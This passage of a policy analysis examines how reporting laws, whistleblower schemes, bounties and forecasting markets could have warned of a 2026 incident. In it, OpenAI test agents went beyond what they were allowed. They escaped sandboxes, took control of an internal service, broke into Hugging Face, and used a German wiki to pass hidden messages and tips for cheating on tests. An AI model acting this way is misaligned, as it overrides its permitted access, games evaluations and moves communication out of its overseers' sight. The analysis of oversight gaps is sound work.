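An outside investigation published on the same day did not test OpenAI's account of what it knew. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the signs from May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, so, as Mission Local noted, they did not examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when.

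OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR said that any important redactions were marked in the report. METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, similarly said that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for their access.

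### The signs inside OpenAI

How the schemes would have treated these signs is a matter of judgement. Suppose a member of the team that saw the agents in late May had wanted to warn someone outside OpenAI. Even if California's SB 53 covered that person's job, they would have struggled to argue that a few messages and some unauthorised internet access showed a danger of catastrophe. The EU's whistleblower directive did not cover the AI Act until 2 August, and the US Senate bill was not law. No scheme offered an award, because there was no penalty to share.

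The employee could still have used the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. But a lack of protection may not have been the main problem, since two employees had reportedly told executives months earlier that tests were poorly monitored. The dismissals of safety researchers came in the autumn, so they can't explain any silence in May.

A bug bounty would have revealed nothing, since outside researchers had no access to the tests. OpenAI followed the usual practice for software flaws when it told JFrog about one on 6 July, a day after investigating the outage. It had no similar practice of telling other companies that its models had started to exploit such flaws, and Hugging Face received no warning.

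No law clearly required OpenAI to report any of the three early signs. SB 53's regular summaries cover a company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and nothing published shows that OpenAI had assessed these events for that risk. The table gives the last day OpenAI could have reported each sign under three existing deadlines, if a law had required it to. It counts the first sign from 26 May, although OpenAI gives only an approximate date.

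| Sign | 72 hours (New York, from 2027) | 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breaches) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May, messages and internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, security alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, control of an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have reported the second and third signs after that date and still complied. Under either shorter deadline, all three reports would have arrived before the break-in, though the last would have left one to three days to act.

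Even a prompt report would have helped only if the recipient had understood it. In August, California's Office of Emergency Services was still writing its procedures for responding to such reports, according to testimony in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew more about the tests than any state official would have, decided on 27 June that the evaluation could continue.

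That decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* recounts that in May, METR had published a report describing 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments. A company that treated every such incident as an emergency would have raised many false alarms. We can't estimate how many from the Hugging Face case, since people know about it because the danger was real.

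Stopping the test might have been justified even if such incidents rarely lead to break-ins. If one in 44 incidents of this kind leads to a break-in at another company, and a break-in costs $20 million, pausing a test is worth up to about $450,000. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and calculating it would require records of the incidents that didn't lead to a break-in.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the activity was real and staff had identified its source, so the new rule would probably have stopped the test if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI also says that the automated system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests. The team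 that noticed the agents in late May did so about six weeks before the break-in.

### Forecasts and markets

OpenAI, Nolan and The Decoder mention no forecasting question or market price that moved before the intrusion. This is weak evidence that none moved, since their accounts did not set out to look for one. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That phrase describes a general expectation without a date or probability.

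A suitable question would at least have rewarded someone for taking METR's May report seriously. Suppose Metaculus had asked on 1 May whether an AI company would admit by the end of the year that its models had broken into another company unprompted. If the crowd stayed at 5% and a forecaster said 20% from 20 May, the forecaster's peer score would have been $100\ln 4 \approx 139$ for each day until the question resolved on 21 July. Averaged over the question's planned 245 days, that is about 35 points. But Hugging Face could not have learned from the forecast which company's models to watch for, or when. Outsiders also could not see the signs of late June and early July, so a stronger reward for updating quickly would not have helped them.

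An OpenAI employee could have bet on what they had seen. In the sponsored market described earlier, raising the price from 5 to 40 cents would have earned about $2,000 if the event happened, which is very little for someone risking their job and possibly prosecution. The safest time to bet was 20 July, when only a few people knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had stopped and announced the intrusion, so a price jump would have revealed only the models' role, about a day early.

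### How California and the EU treated the intrusion

OpenAI announced its involvement one day after finding the link, in a post that did not mention the signs from May (OpenAI (2026)). A week later it added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI staff described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini (2026)).

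At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He said that what the state knew about this and similar incidents came from voluntary disclosure. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED pointed out that the law also excludes some safety tests.

The law's deception category does not require an injury, but it would have applied only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The category excludes only tests designed to draw out deception. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking.

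The agency defended the limit by telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair reason not to require a report of every stolen password, but it is a weak argument against a narrower rule for cases in which a model enters another company's systems without being instructed to, which should be much rarer.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but the audits would have been annual and could easily have missed signs that were only six weeks old. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but within about a month of the intrusion it was asking California to add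 rules to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this request as unusual for a company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation and may be able to ask the questions about OpenAI's knowledge that METR agreed to leave aside.

Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that, according to European Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before announcing them publicly. OpenAI found the link on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the Commission had at most about a day's notice of OpenAI's role. OpenAI's first notice came a week after the break-in had ended, but it seems to have met the EU code's five-day deadline, which would have fallen on 25 July. The AI Office later judged the disclosure insufficient.

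Herbosch and Bastians argue that the AI Act required a report. One possible objection is that, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes, the duty applies to models a company has placed on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, which weakens the objection. It would be stronger if only unreleased models had been involved, as will often be the case when the first signs of a new danger appear.

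### The incidents revealed in September

Another sign had been publicly visible since May. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, a little-used German site about programming, to exchange messages and tips for cheating on tests. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and about half of the accounts had names suggesting a connection with OpenAI. The site's moderator began deleting the pages in June.

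Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Others said some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation, and said the wiki activity did not belong in that report because it was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, described it as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such events. It promised to publish a framework within weeks. The lack of a standard may explain why nobody at OpenAI was sure what to publish, but it is a weaker excuse for not answering a direct question. Nolan reports that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the July intrusion to ask about similar cases, and that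 Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Act produced a warning before the press did. TNW points out that the EU code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm. Members of the European Parliament called on the AI Office to act urgently instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, according to Euronews (2026).

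More cases emerged later that month, involving an Australian government health site and US government agency websites. Koch and two co-authors quote Sam Altman's response to the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." As they also stress, OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion only after Hugging Face had announced it. But OpenAI did so within a day of finding the link, so the wiki is better evidence of a company withholding bad news.

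The moderator who deleted pages in June may have been the first outsider to see OpenAI's agents misbehaving. If the deletions were under way by 19 June, when one agent mentioned them, this was at least three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The moderator may have taken the edits for ordinary spam. OpenAI's safety bounty might have paid for a report, but the usual payment was $250 and reports were supposed to include evidence of material harm. A report sent only to OpenAI might have achieved little, since a team there had already seen similar behaviour.

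A public report could have done more. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic checked 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. News of the wiki in June might have prompted similar searches weeks earlier, possibly including one at OpenAI. In late August, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents recognised what was happening on the wiki. They needed no access to OpenAI's systems, so a prize for finding such activity could have given someone a reason to start looking in May.
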